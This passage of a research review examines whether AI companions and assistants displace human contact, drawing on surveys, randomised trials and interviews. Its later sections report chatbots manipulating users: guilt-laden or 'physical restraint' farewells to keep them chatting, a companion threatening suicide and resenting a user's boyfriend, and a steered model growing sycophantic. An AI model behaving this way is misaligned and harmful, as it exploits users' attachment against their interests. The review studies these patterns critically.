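For premise 1, the relevant figure is −0.17, because it concerns contact itself. It is larger than the tiny effect of −0.02 but still modest, since differences in the intensity of chatbot use would account for only about 3 percent of the differences in how much time people spent with others.

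Even that may not be an effect of the chatbots. The first survey did not ask about time in person, so the study can't show that anyone's contact fell. A user who had always spent half an hour a day with people would look the same as one who had dropped from three hours. The calculation also took chatbot use from the second survey, so it compares different people at a single time. The researchers adjusted for age, gender, relationship status, time on the platform and the likelihood of dropping out, but not for how much company people had at the start. The link could therefore arise because people who already had little company used the chatbots more.

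The team tried to check whether timing mattered by simulating chatbot use at points between the two surveys, blending the first and second measurements in different proportions. Chatbot use was linked to lower well-being in every blend, which they take as a sign that the finding is robust. But the link weakened as they gave more weight to the first survey. That could mean that the effects of chatbots fade quickly, or that people use chatbots more when their lives are going badly.

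The study also lost 63 percent of its participants, mostly because they were no longer active on Prolific, the website where the researchers had recruited them. Those who returned had started with lower well-being, used chatbots less intensively and were more often single. The researchers corrected for differences like these, but could not correct for differences they had not measured. For example, someone who left Prolific because a new job and new friends filled her evenings would be missing from the results.

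Another 108 people came back but had stopped using chatbots, and the main analysis counted their use as zero. Some may have stopped because they had found more company. Leaving them out hardly changed the link between intensity of use and time with people in person (−0.16), but the links for companionship and for telling the chatbot personal things both shrank to −0.11.

The survey questions also add some uncertainty. Someone who spent eight hours a day with people would have given the same answer as someone who spent four. Three of the six questions on well-being were about loneliness, belonging and support, so people with less company would tend to score lower almost by definition. The measure of intensity combined minutes of use with attitudes such as pride in using chatbots, so it is impossible to calculate a displacement rate.

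### Users with few people to confide in

The same group looked more closely at isolated users in *The Rise of AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 1,131 people on Character.AI. It appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026 as *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*. The sample probably overlaps with the panel's, since recruitment and the participants' backgrounds were almost identical, so the two studies are not independent evidence.

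The survey measured social networks by asking how many relatives and friends people could talk to about private matters. Users with fewer confidants were more willing to tell chatbots personal things and more likely to use them for companionship. The simplest explanation is that people who already had fewer confidants turned to chatbots. Chatbot use might instead have shrunk people's networks, but half the users had been on the platform for less than a year, which is a short time for that to happen.

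People who mainly wanted companionship had lower well-being than other users, and the gap was wider among those who disclosed more. In chat histories donated by 237 participants, about 61 percent of the most personal conversations included emotional distress and 18 percent included suicidal thoughts. People in that state would probably report low well-being whether or not they had told a chatbot about it, which may partly explain the difference.

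The survey found that the link between companionship use and lower well-being was about as strong for people with few confidants as for people with many. The link should have been weaker for people with few confidants if companions made up for a lack of friends, and stronger if companions were especially harmful to isolated people.

More surprisingly, more intensive use, for any purpose, was associated with higher well-being, especially among people with few confidants. In the researchers' model, the coefficient for intensity is 0.25 for someone with an average-sized network, 0.36 for someone whose network is one standard deviation smaller, and 0.14 for someone whose network is one standard deviation larger.

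Zhang and colleagues interpret the same result differently, as a sign that heavy use weakens the benefit people get from their friends. The data fit both interpretations, and a single survey isn't enough to tell which is right. But the data don't support Stanford HAI's summary, which links intense use among people with small networks to poor well-being. Those users reported lower well-being than people with large networks, but higher well-being than people with equally small networks who used chatbots less.

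### What Replika users wrote on Reddit

Unlike the Character.AI studies, *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) included people who did not use companions. The researchers collected the public Reddit posts of 1,984 users of the companion app Replika for a year before and a year after they first posted in a Replika forum. They matched these users with three groups: people who posted about chatbots such as ChatGPT, about voice assistants such as Alexa, or about neither.

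The researchers used each person's earlier posting habits, vocabulary and signs of distress to estimate how likely they were to use Replika, then matched Replika users with people in the comparison groups who had similar likelihoods. They then checked whether the Replika users' posts changed more from one year to the next than the comparison groups' posts did. This removes the effect of differences that stay constant, such as a gloomy temperament.

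The share of Replika users' posts in which software detected signs of loneliness increased by about 0.4 to 0.6 percentage points relative to all three comparison groups. The share with signs of suicidal thoughts increased by 0.6 to 1.4 points. But there was no consistent sign that Replika users withdrew from people. They replied to others less, relative to starting their own posts, when compared with the chatbot and voice-assistant groups, but not when compared with people who posted about neither. Their overall posting increased relative to the voice-assistant group and decreased relative to the other two. Posting less on Reddit may also mean spending more time with friends.

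The matching also can't account for events that happen just before someone starts using Replika. If a woman's marriage ends in March and she joins a Replika forum in May, her posts will probably express more loneliness that year than the year before, with or without the app. The researchers appear to have counted posts in the Replika forums, where people often say they downloaded the app because they were lonely.

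Replika removed erotic roleplay in early 2023, and De Freitas describes research showing that users' Reddit posts then became sadder and contained more signs of poor mental health. Some of the increase in distress that Yuan and colleagues found may therefore have come from losing a companion people had grown attached to rather than from having one.

The team also interviewed 18 users of various companion apps. One said she no longer saw the need for a circle of friends: "I feel like Replika is enough for me." She had tried to put people first but usually ended up in bed chatting with the app. Another participant kept running out of things to say to a friend, so he rehearsed with a fictional character who resembled her and found it helped him order his thoughts. The researchers suggest that human company can start to feel like hard work next to a companion that is always available. The interviews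 are good evidence that some users withdraw and others practise for real conversations, but can't show how common either is.

### Studies that found no effect, or more contact

Other surveys have found little connection between companion use and loneliness. Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), surveyed 404 regular users of companion chatbots and found that the amount of use did not directly predict loneliness. Neuroticism, the size of people's social networks and problematic use helped explain how lonely they were. The researchers also sorted users into types. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (Sahandi and Banks, 2026) lists these types, which include "Lonely Light" and "Fulfilled Dependent", so a person can rely heavily on a chatbot without being lonely, or be lonely while using one lightly.

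Sahandi and Banks analysed data on 467 people who used AI socially, mostly through general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT. They sorted these users into five groups, from those who treated the AI as a tool to those who had an intimate bond with it. Users with closer bonds got a stronger sense of care and belonging from the relationship, but the groups differed only slightly in loneliness. If close bonds with AI usually drove people away from their friends, we might expect a bigger difference. But comfort from the AI could be hiding the loss of contact, and neither survey measured time with people.

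Experiments avoid the problem of selection, but few have lasted long. Guingrich and Graziano found that using Replika for three weeks had no overall effect on social health. De Freitas cites a six-week study in which college students who had a companion designed to support well-being came to feel more connected to their university than students who had none. This result goes against the idea that companions generally make users withdraw, though students could feel more connected to their university without spending more time with people there.

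The clearest evidence that talking to an AI can increase contact with people comes from an experiment by Maheshka, Folk and Dunn, described by the Association for Psychological Science. Participants thought of a difficult conversation they needed to have with someone. Half prepared for it with an AI, and the other half talked to the AI about something irrelevant. Those who prepared were more likely to later have the conversation. Because the researchers decided who prepared, the difference can't be explained by more willing people choosing to prepare. The result supports the hopeful version of the shy teenager's story, in which practicing with an AI leads to talking with people. But the experiment tested one practice session for a particular conversation, which is very different from spending an hour with an AI companion every night.

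### Who loses contact, and how much

The evidence that loneliness leads people to chatbots is stronger than the evidence that chatbots keep them from other people. Folk and Dunn found the first pattern with both of their measures, and it fits the reasons users give for starting. It remains plausible that chatbots replace time with people, but no study described here measured how much time companion users spent with people both before and after they started using the software.

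Even when researchers assign people to use a chatbot, the most worrying results often come from differences the researchers did not control. In the four-week ChatGPT trial by Fang and colleagues, for example, people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but they may have been worse off to begin with. De Freitas considers a four-week trial and a 12-month panel the strongest evidence for harm to users' social lives, but notes that neither included a group without AI.

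It is also unclear who loses the most contact with other people. Isolated people seem more likely to seek companionship from chatbots, but they don't necessarily lose more contact as a result. Dunn told the Association for Psychological Science that nobody knows whether chatbots help or harm severely lonely people. The long studies of Character.AI users and of chatbot use in four countries covered only adults, so they provide no direct evidence about teenagers.

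A small average effect could also hide large losses for a few people. If 95 of 100 companion users saw other people as much as ever and the other five each lost two hours a day with others, the average loss would be six minutes a day. A survey that asked a few hundred people to choose from six answers could easily miss a change that small, even though those five might have lost most of their time with other people.

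## Contact lost when software does tasks and services

Software with no social purpose can also reduce human contact. It can answer questions that people used to ask each other, and it can let a shop, bank or care provider manage with fewer staff. The evidence on the first effect is much better than the evidence on the second. In one randomised trial, people who gave up AI assistants for two weeks became slightly less lonely and reported seeing more people. Short exchanges with strangers seem to make people feel better at the time, but there is little evidence on how much contact customers and patients lose when there are fewer staff.

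### Two weeks without AI assistants

Zhao and colleagues ran the trial between May and July 2026 with 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They randomly assigned 306 people to give up AI assistants for 14 days and 319 to do so for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses of AI services and checked participants' ChatGPT histories for conversations on any device. About 84 percent of participants said they used ChatGPT most often for productivity, so the trial mostly tested practical use, not companionship.

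The table compares how much the two groups changed from the start of the trial. A positive number means a larger increase in the two-week group.

| Outcome | Difference in standard deviations | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness during the trial | −0.10 | Yes |
| Loneliness two weeks after the trial | −0.16 | Yes |
| In-person interactions | +0.18 | Yes |
| Social support | +0.10 | Yes |
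| Satisfaction with social interactions | +0.14 | No |
| Daily time spent socialising | +0.13 | No |
| Daily time spent working | −0.05 | No |

These effects are small. If loneliness scores follow a bell curve, a fall of 0.10 standard deviations would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 46th. Mood and general psychological well-being did not change significantly, either during the trial or two weeks later.

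Over the two weeks, the average difference in time spent socialising between people who gave up AI and the other group was not statistically significant, but the gap grew significantly, by about 0.024 standard deviations a day. The claim in the paper's abstract that giving up AI increased socialising is therefore only partly right. If the trend was steady, the gap would have been almost zero in the first few days and about 0.3 standard deviations by the end. People may need time to get back into the habit of asking each other things.

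Working time hardly differed between the groups, so the extra contact does not seem to have come from working less. There is also no sign that AI had been giving people shorter working days and more time for friends, which the time-saving hypothesis predicts.

### What the participants thought had happened

At the end of the trial, the researchers asked the two-week group to describe how their social interactions had changed. About 42 percent of the responses described an improvement, another 42 percent little or no change, and 9 percent a change that was mixed or for the worse. Some participants also gave reasons:

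| Explanation | Share of responses |
|---|---|
| Sought out more interaction, or spent longer in conversations | 18.8% |
| Had more free time or fewer distractions, from less time on devices | 9.2% |
| Felt more present or genuine in conversation | 8.5% |
| Turned to people for help or interaction they would have sought from AI | 7.7% |

The last row is the most direct evidence that AI assistants substitute for people. Participants mentioned asking relatives for recipes and brainstorming with colleagues, for example. But 7.7 percent is only about 20 people. The true share could be higher, because the question was open-ended and someone who had asked her brother about a tax form might not have thought to mention it.

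The second and third rows suggest a different explanation, that the device causes the trouble rather than the answers it gives. In a review of research on smartphones, Kushlev et al. describe an experiment in which 221 students felt more inattentive in a week when they kept their phones within reach with alerts on than in a week with phones away and alerts off. Someone who stops consulting ChatGPT at dinner may listen better because they are no longer using their phone.

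Another result fits the idea that AI takes over people's roles. Loneliness fell more among participants with older ChatGPT accounts, but their usual daily time on it made no difference. If AI displaced contact mainly by taking up time, we would expect the heaviest users to gain most from stopping. But people who signed up early may differ from later users in other ways.

The researchers also tested whether changes in people's social lives after one week helped explain their loneliness at the end. Time spent socialising and satisfaction with social interactions both appeared to account for some of the effect. This analysis was exploratory, and the researchers did not randomly assign participants to socialise more, so people who felt less lonely for some other reason might have gone out more as a result.

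### How much weight the trial can bear

The trial's main strength is that researchers randomly selected who gave up AI for two weeks, so loneliness before the trial can't explain the results as it can in surveys of companion users. The trial also has several weaknesses.

The participants were volunteers who would accept $40 a week to stop using AI. People who depend on it most would probably have refused, and they might have responded differently. Each person in the two-week group could earn an $80 bonus for complying, while those in the one-day group could earn $5.71. That may be why only 14 percent of the two-week group dropped out before the final survey, compared with 26 percent of the others. The researchers adjusted for the uneven dropout and got similar estimates.

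All the social outcomes were self-reported. Participants knew they had given up AI, and the researchers kept asking how many people they had seen, so many could have guessed the purpose of the study. Having the control group give up AI for a day was meant to reduce this problem, but giving it up for one day is much easier than for 14. But participants didn't report being in a better mood, as they probably would have if they had wanted to please the researchers.

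Some participants cheated, but 81 percent of those who finished in the two-week group complied fully, as far as the researchers could tell. The extension could detect ChatGPT use on a phone but might miss the use of a rival app. Undetected use would normally make the measured effects smaller than the real ones.

The results are also imprecise. The researchers chose a sample large enough to detect effects of 0.3 standard deviations, three times the effect they found on loneliness during the trial. Judging from the reported significance levels, the true effect could be close to zero or nearly twice the estimate. The researchers also departed from their registered plan by using all the survey waves instead of just the first and last, although the planned analysis gave similar results.

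The lasting fall in loneliness is harder to explain. Two weeks after the trial, the two-week group reported using AI less than the control group, but usage records from those who shared them showed no significant difference. Only 442 of the 625 participants answered the follow-up survey, so the larger effect measured then is weak evidence that the effect grew after the trial.

Hall's caution about experiments in which people break a habit also applies here. A worker who can't use ChatGPT for two weeks has to ask somebody, whereas before 2022 she might have used a search engine. The trial is still the best evidence that ordinary AI assistants displace some human contact. The paper reports the effects in standard deviations, not minutes, so it doesn't give a displacement rate.

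### Asking AI instead of a colleague

FM magazine's *Employees increasingly consult AI, not coworkers* reports on a 2026 survey of more than 22,000 people by MyIQ, a company that sells intelligence tests and cognitive training. Of employees who regularly use AI, 74 percent said they now ask a chatbot questions they would once have asked a colleague. About 59 percent said they asked colleagues for second opinions less often, and 48 percent said spontaneous conversations at work had become less frequent. MyIQ says the findings do not establish that AI weakens relationships at work.

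Another company survey, by ELMO Software, suggests a less complete change. It found that 42 percent of 1,068 Australian employees still go to a manager or colleague first, according to HR Reporter's *Why ask a colleague when you can ask Claude?*

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, studied its own staff in 2025 and found that they now took many questions to Claude first that they used to ask colleagues. One employee put 80 to 90 percent of questions to Claude but also asked far more questions than before, so that percentage alone doesn't measure how much contact with colleagues was lost. For example, if an engineer used to ask colleagues 10 questions a week and now asks 60 in total, 85 percent of them to an AI, she still asks colleagues nine. About half the staff said their collaboration with their teams had not changed. Others worked less with colleagues, and one senior engineer was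 sad that junior staff came with fewer questions, but accepted that they now got better answers and learned faster.

*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), the largest experiment on AI at work, used software records instead of people's impressions to track 7,137 workers at 66 large firms. Half of them received Microsoft's Copilot assistant for six months. Regular users spent 3.6 fewer hours a week on email, a drop of 31 percent, but no less time in meetings.

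The meetings result is mildly reassuring. Email is human contact too, but workers may have saved time on it by reading summaries while exchanging just as many messages. The records also would not have included questions asked across a desk, which are the kind of contact people say they have lost. The trial ran in 2023 and 2024, when the typical participant had only one close colleague with Copilot and the assistant could do much less than current ones.

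Chow and colleagues studied which kinds of help people might stop seeking from coworkers when they use AI. Workers imagined different scenarios and rated, on a five-point scale, how much they would value, seek and use a coworker's feedback. Using AI lowered the score by 0.41 points for brainstorming and 0.26 for checking work. It made no significant difference when workers wanted reassurance or were looking for facts. Workers were already least inclined to involve coworkers in looking for facts, so AI had less contact to replace. Whether the AI helped with a task or did all of it also made no significant difference.

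Working with AI might also push people towards their colleagues. In *No Person Is an Island*, Tang, Koopman and colleagues (2023) ran four studies with 794 employees in Taiwan, Indonesia, the United States and Malaysia. Employees who interacted more with AI systems tended to feel lonelier, and to sleep worse and drink more after work. But they also tended to feel a greater need for company and to help their coworkers more. The AI systems mostly gathered information and made recommendations, so the findings may not apply to assistants that can hold a conversation.

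### Students who send each other to ChatGPT

AI can reduce contact even for people who don't use it. For *All Roads Lead to ChatGPT*, Hou, Man and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 computing students at seven North American universities in 2024. Thirteen described AI as a go-between when students asked each other for help. One woman who had never used it noticed that when she asked friends for a hint, they gave her code from ChatGPT. Another student admitted pasting classmates' questions into ChatGPT and sending them the answers, for which they thanked her warmly.

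The students also missed the camaraderie of struggling with an assignment together, and learning things from people that they hadn't thought to ask about. Eleven had noticed effects on their student community, such as greater isolation. One said her classes still had group chats on Discord, a messaging service, but hardly anyone posted because ChatGPT answered most of their questions. A fourth-year student on the board of an honour society saw less contact between beginners and experienced students.

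As in the bridge club, a student who would rather ask people finds fewer of them in a quiet group chat. But 17 interviews can't show how common this is, and the researchers call the changes anecdotal. Class chats can also go quiet because students have moved to another app or have an easier assignment that term.

### What brief exchanges are worth

Many of the exchanges that software replaces are with weak ties. In *Is Efficiency Overrated?*, Sandstrom and Dunn (2014) randomly assigned customers at a Starbucks either to chat briefly with the barista or to buy their coffee as efficiently as possible. According to Kushlev and colleagues, those who chatted left with a greater sense of belonging.

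Kushlev's team also describes an experiment by Epley and Schroeder in which commuters in Chicago talked to a stranger on public transport. The commuters expected fewer than half of their fellow passengers to be willing to talk, but nobody reported being snubbed, and the conversations improved their mood more than they had predicted. If people underestimate how pleasant these conversations are, they may choose the machine too often, even by their own standards.

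The evidence that these moments improve people's lives overall is weaker. Medical Xpress (2023) reports on two surveys, of 3,266 and 60,141 people, in which those who greeted, thanked or talked to strangers were more satisfied with their lives. But people who are already satisfied may be more inclined to greet strangers, and people in friendly neighbourhoods have more chances to do so.

The experiments avoid that problem but cover only minutes. In the first campus experiment by Kushlev and colleagues, students who used their phones to find a building also trusted other people less, but this did not happen in the larger second experiment. The researchers don't expect their results to apply where other people are unavailable or unwilling to help. For example, a visitor lost in an empty business park at night has nobody to ask for directions, so using a map doesn't replace a conversation.

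### Shops, banks and public services

The Starbucks experiment changed how customers behaved at a staffed counter, but it did not test what happens when the counter closes. Kushlev's team also had no data on customers who order through the app. No study described here measured people's contact before and after a shop installed self-checkouts, a bank moved online or a public office replaced its desk with a website, so what follows is mostly inference.

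For most customers, the direct loss from self-service is probably small. Giving up a two-minute exchange with a cashier three times a week means losing about five hours of contact a year. A woman with a family and a job would hardly notice, but a man who lives alone and has no visitors might lose three of his five conversations a week. An average across all customers would hide his loss, and the Lubben scale would probably miss it too.

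People visit banks and public offices less often than supermarkets, but may discuss something important there. Part of the value of these visits may be in what staff notice. A clerk who has served a customer for years might see that he has become confused, or ask why he is withdrawing his savings. Online forms usually collect only the answers to set questions. But many people waited a long time and saw a different clerk at each visit, so the website should be compared with that service rather than with an ideal branch.

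Better evidence should be possible, because banks and shops close counters in different places at different times. Researchers could follow customers in towns about to lose a branch and in similar towns that are keeping theirs, and count all their conversations, including brief ones. They would also need to count conversations that replace those at the counter, since some customers might start going to a café or ringing a call centre instead.

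### Care technology that replaces visits

Care technology could remove much more contact, because a home carer may stay for half an hour. Suppose a woman has two 30-minute visits a day, one of them mainly to check that she takes her tablets. If the council gives her an automatic dispenser and cancels that visit, she loses three and a half hours of company a week. If she spends one minute a day using the dispenser, she loses 30 minutes of contact for each minute of use, a displacement rate of 30. If the council keeps the visit, the dispenser gives the carer more time to sit and talk.

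The effect therefore depends largely on how the provider uses the time it saves, as Sparrow and Sparrow argued about lifting robots. A carer who checks on a client by video still gives her some company, though probably for less time than a visit would, and can't make her a cup of tea.

Trials of care robots don't settle whether replacing visits with robots makes people more isolated. In the study of 60 older adults living alone, those given a robot became less isolated than the control group, but the researchers compared having a robot with not having one. A council deciding whether to replace visits needs a trial that compares the technology with the visits and records how long carers, relatives and neighbours spend with each person.

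Liu, Lin and colleagues (2025) found in *No man is an island* that hospitality workers who worked alongside service robots were less lonely when the robots had more social presence, partly because the workers built a rapport with them. We can infer little from this about guests or patients, who may have valued talking to the staff.

### People who find the contact hard

Some people benefit from avoiding these exchanges. A man with a stammer may dread telephoning his bank, and a woman may prefer to order a test for a sexually transmitted infection without explaining herself to a receptionist. Others have learned to expect rudeness or suspicion from staff. A carer's visit can also be intrusive, particularly if a different stranger comes into the bathroom each week.

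Asking people for help also has drawbacks. Chow and colleagues note that workers risk looking incompetent and feeling indebted, and they cite research in which people who sought help from AI felt more autonomous and less indebted than those who asked coworkers. One student told Hou and colleagues that she had to read people's tone and judge whether they were in a hurry, but "with ChatGPT, you don't have to be polite". In the campus experiments, students with phones felt less tense and more self-sufficient than those without. In the larger experiment, all the students with phones found the building, while 12 percent of those without phones did not.

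The commuter experiment suggests that some people who avoid strangers would enjoy talking to them more than they expect. That is a reason to encourage them to try, but an average improvement among ordinary commuters doesn't show that everyone would benefit, and it is weak evidence about people with severe social anxiety. It is also unclear whether anxious people are the main ones replacing colleagues with AI. In the study by Chow and colleagues, socially anxious workers were not significantly less inclined than others to seek a colleague's help after using AI.

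The relief of avoiding strangers could also make contact harder later, if people lose the confidence to speak to them. Or it could make other contact easier, since someone who no longer has to work up the courage to deal with the bank may feel more able to go to a party. None of the studies described here followed such people for long enough to find out.

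## Which design features increase attachment and withdrawal

Lonely people might become attached to a chatbot whatever its design, and see less of others for reasons unrelated to the chatbot. Testing premise 4 of the case against designers, that a feature of the design caused the loss of contact, therefore requires trials that vary only that feature. Such trials show that a warmer, more personal manner makes people more attached to a chatbot, and that pressure to stay when they say goodbye keeps them talking longer. None of the trials described here shows that either feature makes people withdraw from each other.

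### Turning a chatbot's warmth up and down

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports two trials with a total of 3,534 British adults. The team, mainly from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, wanted to control an AI's relationship-seeking behaviour as precisely as a drug dose. This behaviour included humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience, gradual self-disclosure and signs of personal investment in the user.

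Written instructions were too unreliable for this, because users can override them by asking a chatbot to act differently. The researchers used a steering vector instead. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers, called activations, which the next layer works on. A steering vector is another list of numbers, which researchers add to the activations at one layer to push the model's replies in a chosen direction:

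**New activations = original activations + strength × steering vector**

To make the vector, the team generated about 16,000 examples, each pairing a relationship-seeking reply with a relationship-avoiding one. They then adjusted the vector until adding it made relationship-seeking replies more likely and subtracting it made relationship-avoiding replies more likely. They applied it to a middle layer of Llama 3.1, an openly available model from Meta, at strengths of −1, −0.5, 0, +0.5 and +1, where 0 left the model's behavior unchanged. For example, if an activation was 2.0 and the matching number in the vector was 0.4, a strength of +0.5 would raise the activation to 2.2, and a strength of −1 would lower it to 1.6.

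In a separate test with 297 people, the chatbot seemed steadily more relationship-seeking as the strength rose, and its replies stayed coherent. But the vector also made the model more sycophantic. On a standard test, 37 percent of its answers were sycophantic at a strength of −1.5 and 89 percent at +1.5, a slightly wider range of strengths than the trials used. We therefore can't tell from the trials how much of the effect came from the chatbot's apparent feelings and how much from its agreeing with people.

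### Four weeks of conversations

In the main trial, 2,028 people signed up to talk to the chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the five strengths, to either emotional topics or debates about British policy, and to a chatbot with or without memory of earlier conversations. In the second trial, 1,506 other people had a single session and answered questions again a month later.

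The table compares the two relationship-seeking strengths with the two relationship-avoiding ones in the main trial.

| Participants' ratings (0–100) | Difference in points |
|---|---|
| Felt connected and understood | +10.3 |
| Found the chatbot engaging | +7.4 |
| Felt sad that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 |
| Expected to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Liked the chatbot | +5.4 |
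| Relied on the chatbot | +2.7 |
| Felt comfortable sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 |
| Found the chatbot helpful | +0.2 (not statistically significant) |

Attachment peaked at a warmth strength of +0.5 and was lower at +1, possibly because people found so much emotion off-putting in a machine. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models from various developers and estimated that the typical one released in 2025 was equivalent to a strength of about +0.28, more than halfway from the neutral setting to the one that produced the most attachment.

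People rated the warmer chatbots 11 points more engaging than the cooler ones in the first conversation, but only 4 points more by the twentieth. Participants also felt less understood as the weeks passed, especially by the warmer chatbots. Yet their sadness at the end of each week rose by about 1.9 points a week, and more steeply with the warmer chatbots. Most of that rise came in the last week, when people were about to lose access, so it may reflect losing the chatbot more than a steadily growing attachment.

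Research on addiction distinguishes liking something from wanting it, because people can go on wanting things they enjoy less and less. The researchers sorted participants by whether their liking for the chatbot and their sadness at the end of each week rose or fell over the month. About 23 percent liked it less while becoming sadder to stop, which the researchers treat as a sign of dependency. About one more person showed this pattern for every 23 given a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a relationship-avoiding one (the "number needed to harm"), roughly the difference between 21 people in 100 and 25. The figure was about one more for every 11 when people who discussed emotional topics with a relationship-seeking chatbot were compared with people who discussed politics with a relationship-avoiding one.

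This finding is much milder than the word "harm" suggests. The pattern depends on the direction of two trends, so someone could fit it after losing a little interest and feeling slightly sadder on the final Friday. Fitting the pattern is not a diagnosis, and someone who is sorry to lose a chatbot can still see her friends as often as before.

The more direct evidence on people's social lives was reassuring. The researchers combined answers from the UCLA loneliness scale and the Lubben scale into a score for social health. After a month, people with warmer chatbots scored 0.04 standard deviations higher than people with cooler ones, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.02 to 0.10. The difference was not discernible from zero, and any harmful effect on this score at this amount of use was probably very small. But neither scale measures how much time people spend together. Both groups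 also had the same scheduled time with a chatbot, so comparing them can't show whether both lost human contact.

### Memory, voice and topic

In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, giving the chatbot a memory had almost no effect on attachment, although participants certainly noticed it. Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had begun romantic relationships with AI companions as young adults for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, and one said she felt her companion had genuinely remembered small details when it brought them up much later. But participants in the trial felt that the warmer chatbots remembered more, even without a memory. This suggests that a chatbot's manner can make people feel known even if it has no memory, though memory might matter more over a year than over a month.

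The conversation topic mattered more. People assigned to emotional topics relied on the chatbot 8.6 points more than those assigned to politics, and were more willing to confide in it. They ended the month with slightly worse emotional health, by 0.06 standard deviations. The researchers think emotional conversations may have replaced more beneficial ones, since people who talked about politics improved relative to those who had only one session. That last comparison is weaker because people were not randomly assigned between the two trials.

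The four-week ChatGPT trial by Fang and colleagues, a team from MIT and OpenAI, also varied the topic of conversation. The researchers assigned each of the 981 participants to one of three modes (text, neutral voice or engaging voice) and one of three conversation types (open-ended, personal or non-personal). This made nine groups, with about 109 people in each if they were equal. They measured loneliness, socialising with people, emotional dependence and problematic use. MIT Media Lab says the aim was to find out how specific features of the product affect users.

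The reported results changed between versions of the paper. The first version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, appeared in March 2025 and attracted wide press coverage. *Balancing promise and concern in AI therapy* (Ophir, Tikochinski and colleagues, 2025) quotes its main conclusion, that people were less lonely afterwards, "especially after interacting with an engaging voice-based chatbot". The first version also reported that socialising declined less among people assigned to non-personal conversations.

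The abstract of the latest version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (October 2025), reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions. People and chatbots behaved differently across the groups, but the four outcomes did not detectably differ. The trial is therefore no longer evidence that a voice relieves loneliness or that personal topics reduce socialising.

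This does not contradict the steering trial. A lively voice differs from claims of friendship, and a trial with about 330 people per mode can miss effects that one with about 1,000 per topic can find. Participants also used ChatGPT for an average of only about five minutes a day.

### Why heavy use is a different kind of evidence

The finding that appears in both versions is that people who used the chatbot more had worse outcomes, including less socialising. Although this comes from a randomised trial, it is not a randomised result, because the researchers assigned only the mode and the type of conversation, and participants decided how long to talk.

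Suppose a woman's flatmate moves out in the second week of the trial, so she socialises less and talks to ChatGPT more. Random assignment makes women like her about equally common in the text and voice groups, but they will still be more common among heavy users than light users, because their circumstances led them to talk more. OpenAI itself describes the links between extended use and worse outcomes as correlational, not causal.

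Ophir and colleagues make a similar objection, but one of their arguments goes too far because the analysis adjusted for starting scores. They imagine a very lonely man who uses the chatbot heavily and improves from 32 to 22 on the loneliness scale. They say the analysis would link his heavy use to loneliness because he is still lonelier than most participants. But the analysis should have compared him with people who began equally lonely, so his improvement would count in the chatbot's favour. This adjustment doesn't account for events during the month, however, or for differences that a short questionnaire misses.

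They are right that the remedy is to assign people different amounts of use. They also warn that weak evidence of harm does not show that use is safe, especially after only four weeks of light use.

### Pressure to stay

De Freitas's description of manipulative farewells comes from *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), which combines an audit of apps with experiments. For the audit, the researchers held short conversations on six apps, said goodbye 200 times on each, and classified the replies.

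| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average for the first five apps is 37.4 percent, the figure most often quoted. Including Flourish, a mental health and wellness app, lowers it to about 31 percent. The most common tactic was suggesting that the user was leaving too soon. Others included claiming to need the user, demanding an answer, hinting at something still to say, and describing physical restraint, such as grabbing the user's arm.

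In the main experiment, 1,161 people talked to a chatbot named Jessie for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. Jessie replied with either a polite farewell or one of five manipulative messages, chosen at random. Participants could then leave or keep chatting for up to 10 more minutes. In a later study, 1,137 other people read one of these exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

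| Reply to the goodbye | Average stay afterwards | Messages sent afterwards | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite or neutral farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hint of something more to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Physical restraint | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demand for an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

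All five manipulative replies kept people longer, and because the researchers chose the replies at random, this is good evidence that the replies caused people to stay. The hint worked by making people curious, and the other replies seem to have worked partly by annoying them; enjoyment was not the reason people stayed. Feelings of guilt made no measurable difference, but that may only be because people had met the chatbot just 15 minutes earlier. In a sample of 250 conversations, about 75 percent of the people who wrote back repeated that they were leaving, many of them politely. In another experiment, the hint worked equally well after 5 minutes of conversation and after 15.

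The abstract's claim that these replies raised engagement "by up to 14x" can only refer to the number of messages. The largest increase in time spent was about 82 seconds. At that rate, someone who got such a reply every night would spend less than 10 extra minutes a week on the app. Many users would never see one, because only about a quarter of companion users in a preliminary study said goodbye before leaving. The widower could leave a minute and a half late and still get to his bridge club. He would lose more if the appeals gradually persuaded him that he ought not to leave, but the experiments did not test for this because they used single conversations with strangers.

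The interviews by Chen and Hiniker show that in longer relationships, companions can pressure users over their contact with other people. One woman said her companion told her to change her dress before a party and threatened suicide when she wanted to break up. Another was visiting her boyfriend when her companion sent a notification asking why she was "with a person and not me right now". When a third told hers that she wanted to go out and talk to people, it agreed that she should but added, "until then, you always have me".

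Chen and Hiniker use the term "relationship-based deceptive patterns" for designs that benefit the product by exploiting people's urge to look after relationships. In one case, a student using ChatGPT, which is not a companion app, mentioned that he was tired of studying. The reply turned to whether he would stop talking to the chatbot once his life improved, and he found himself asking it what was wrong.

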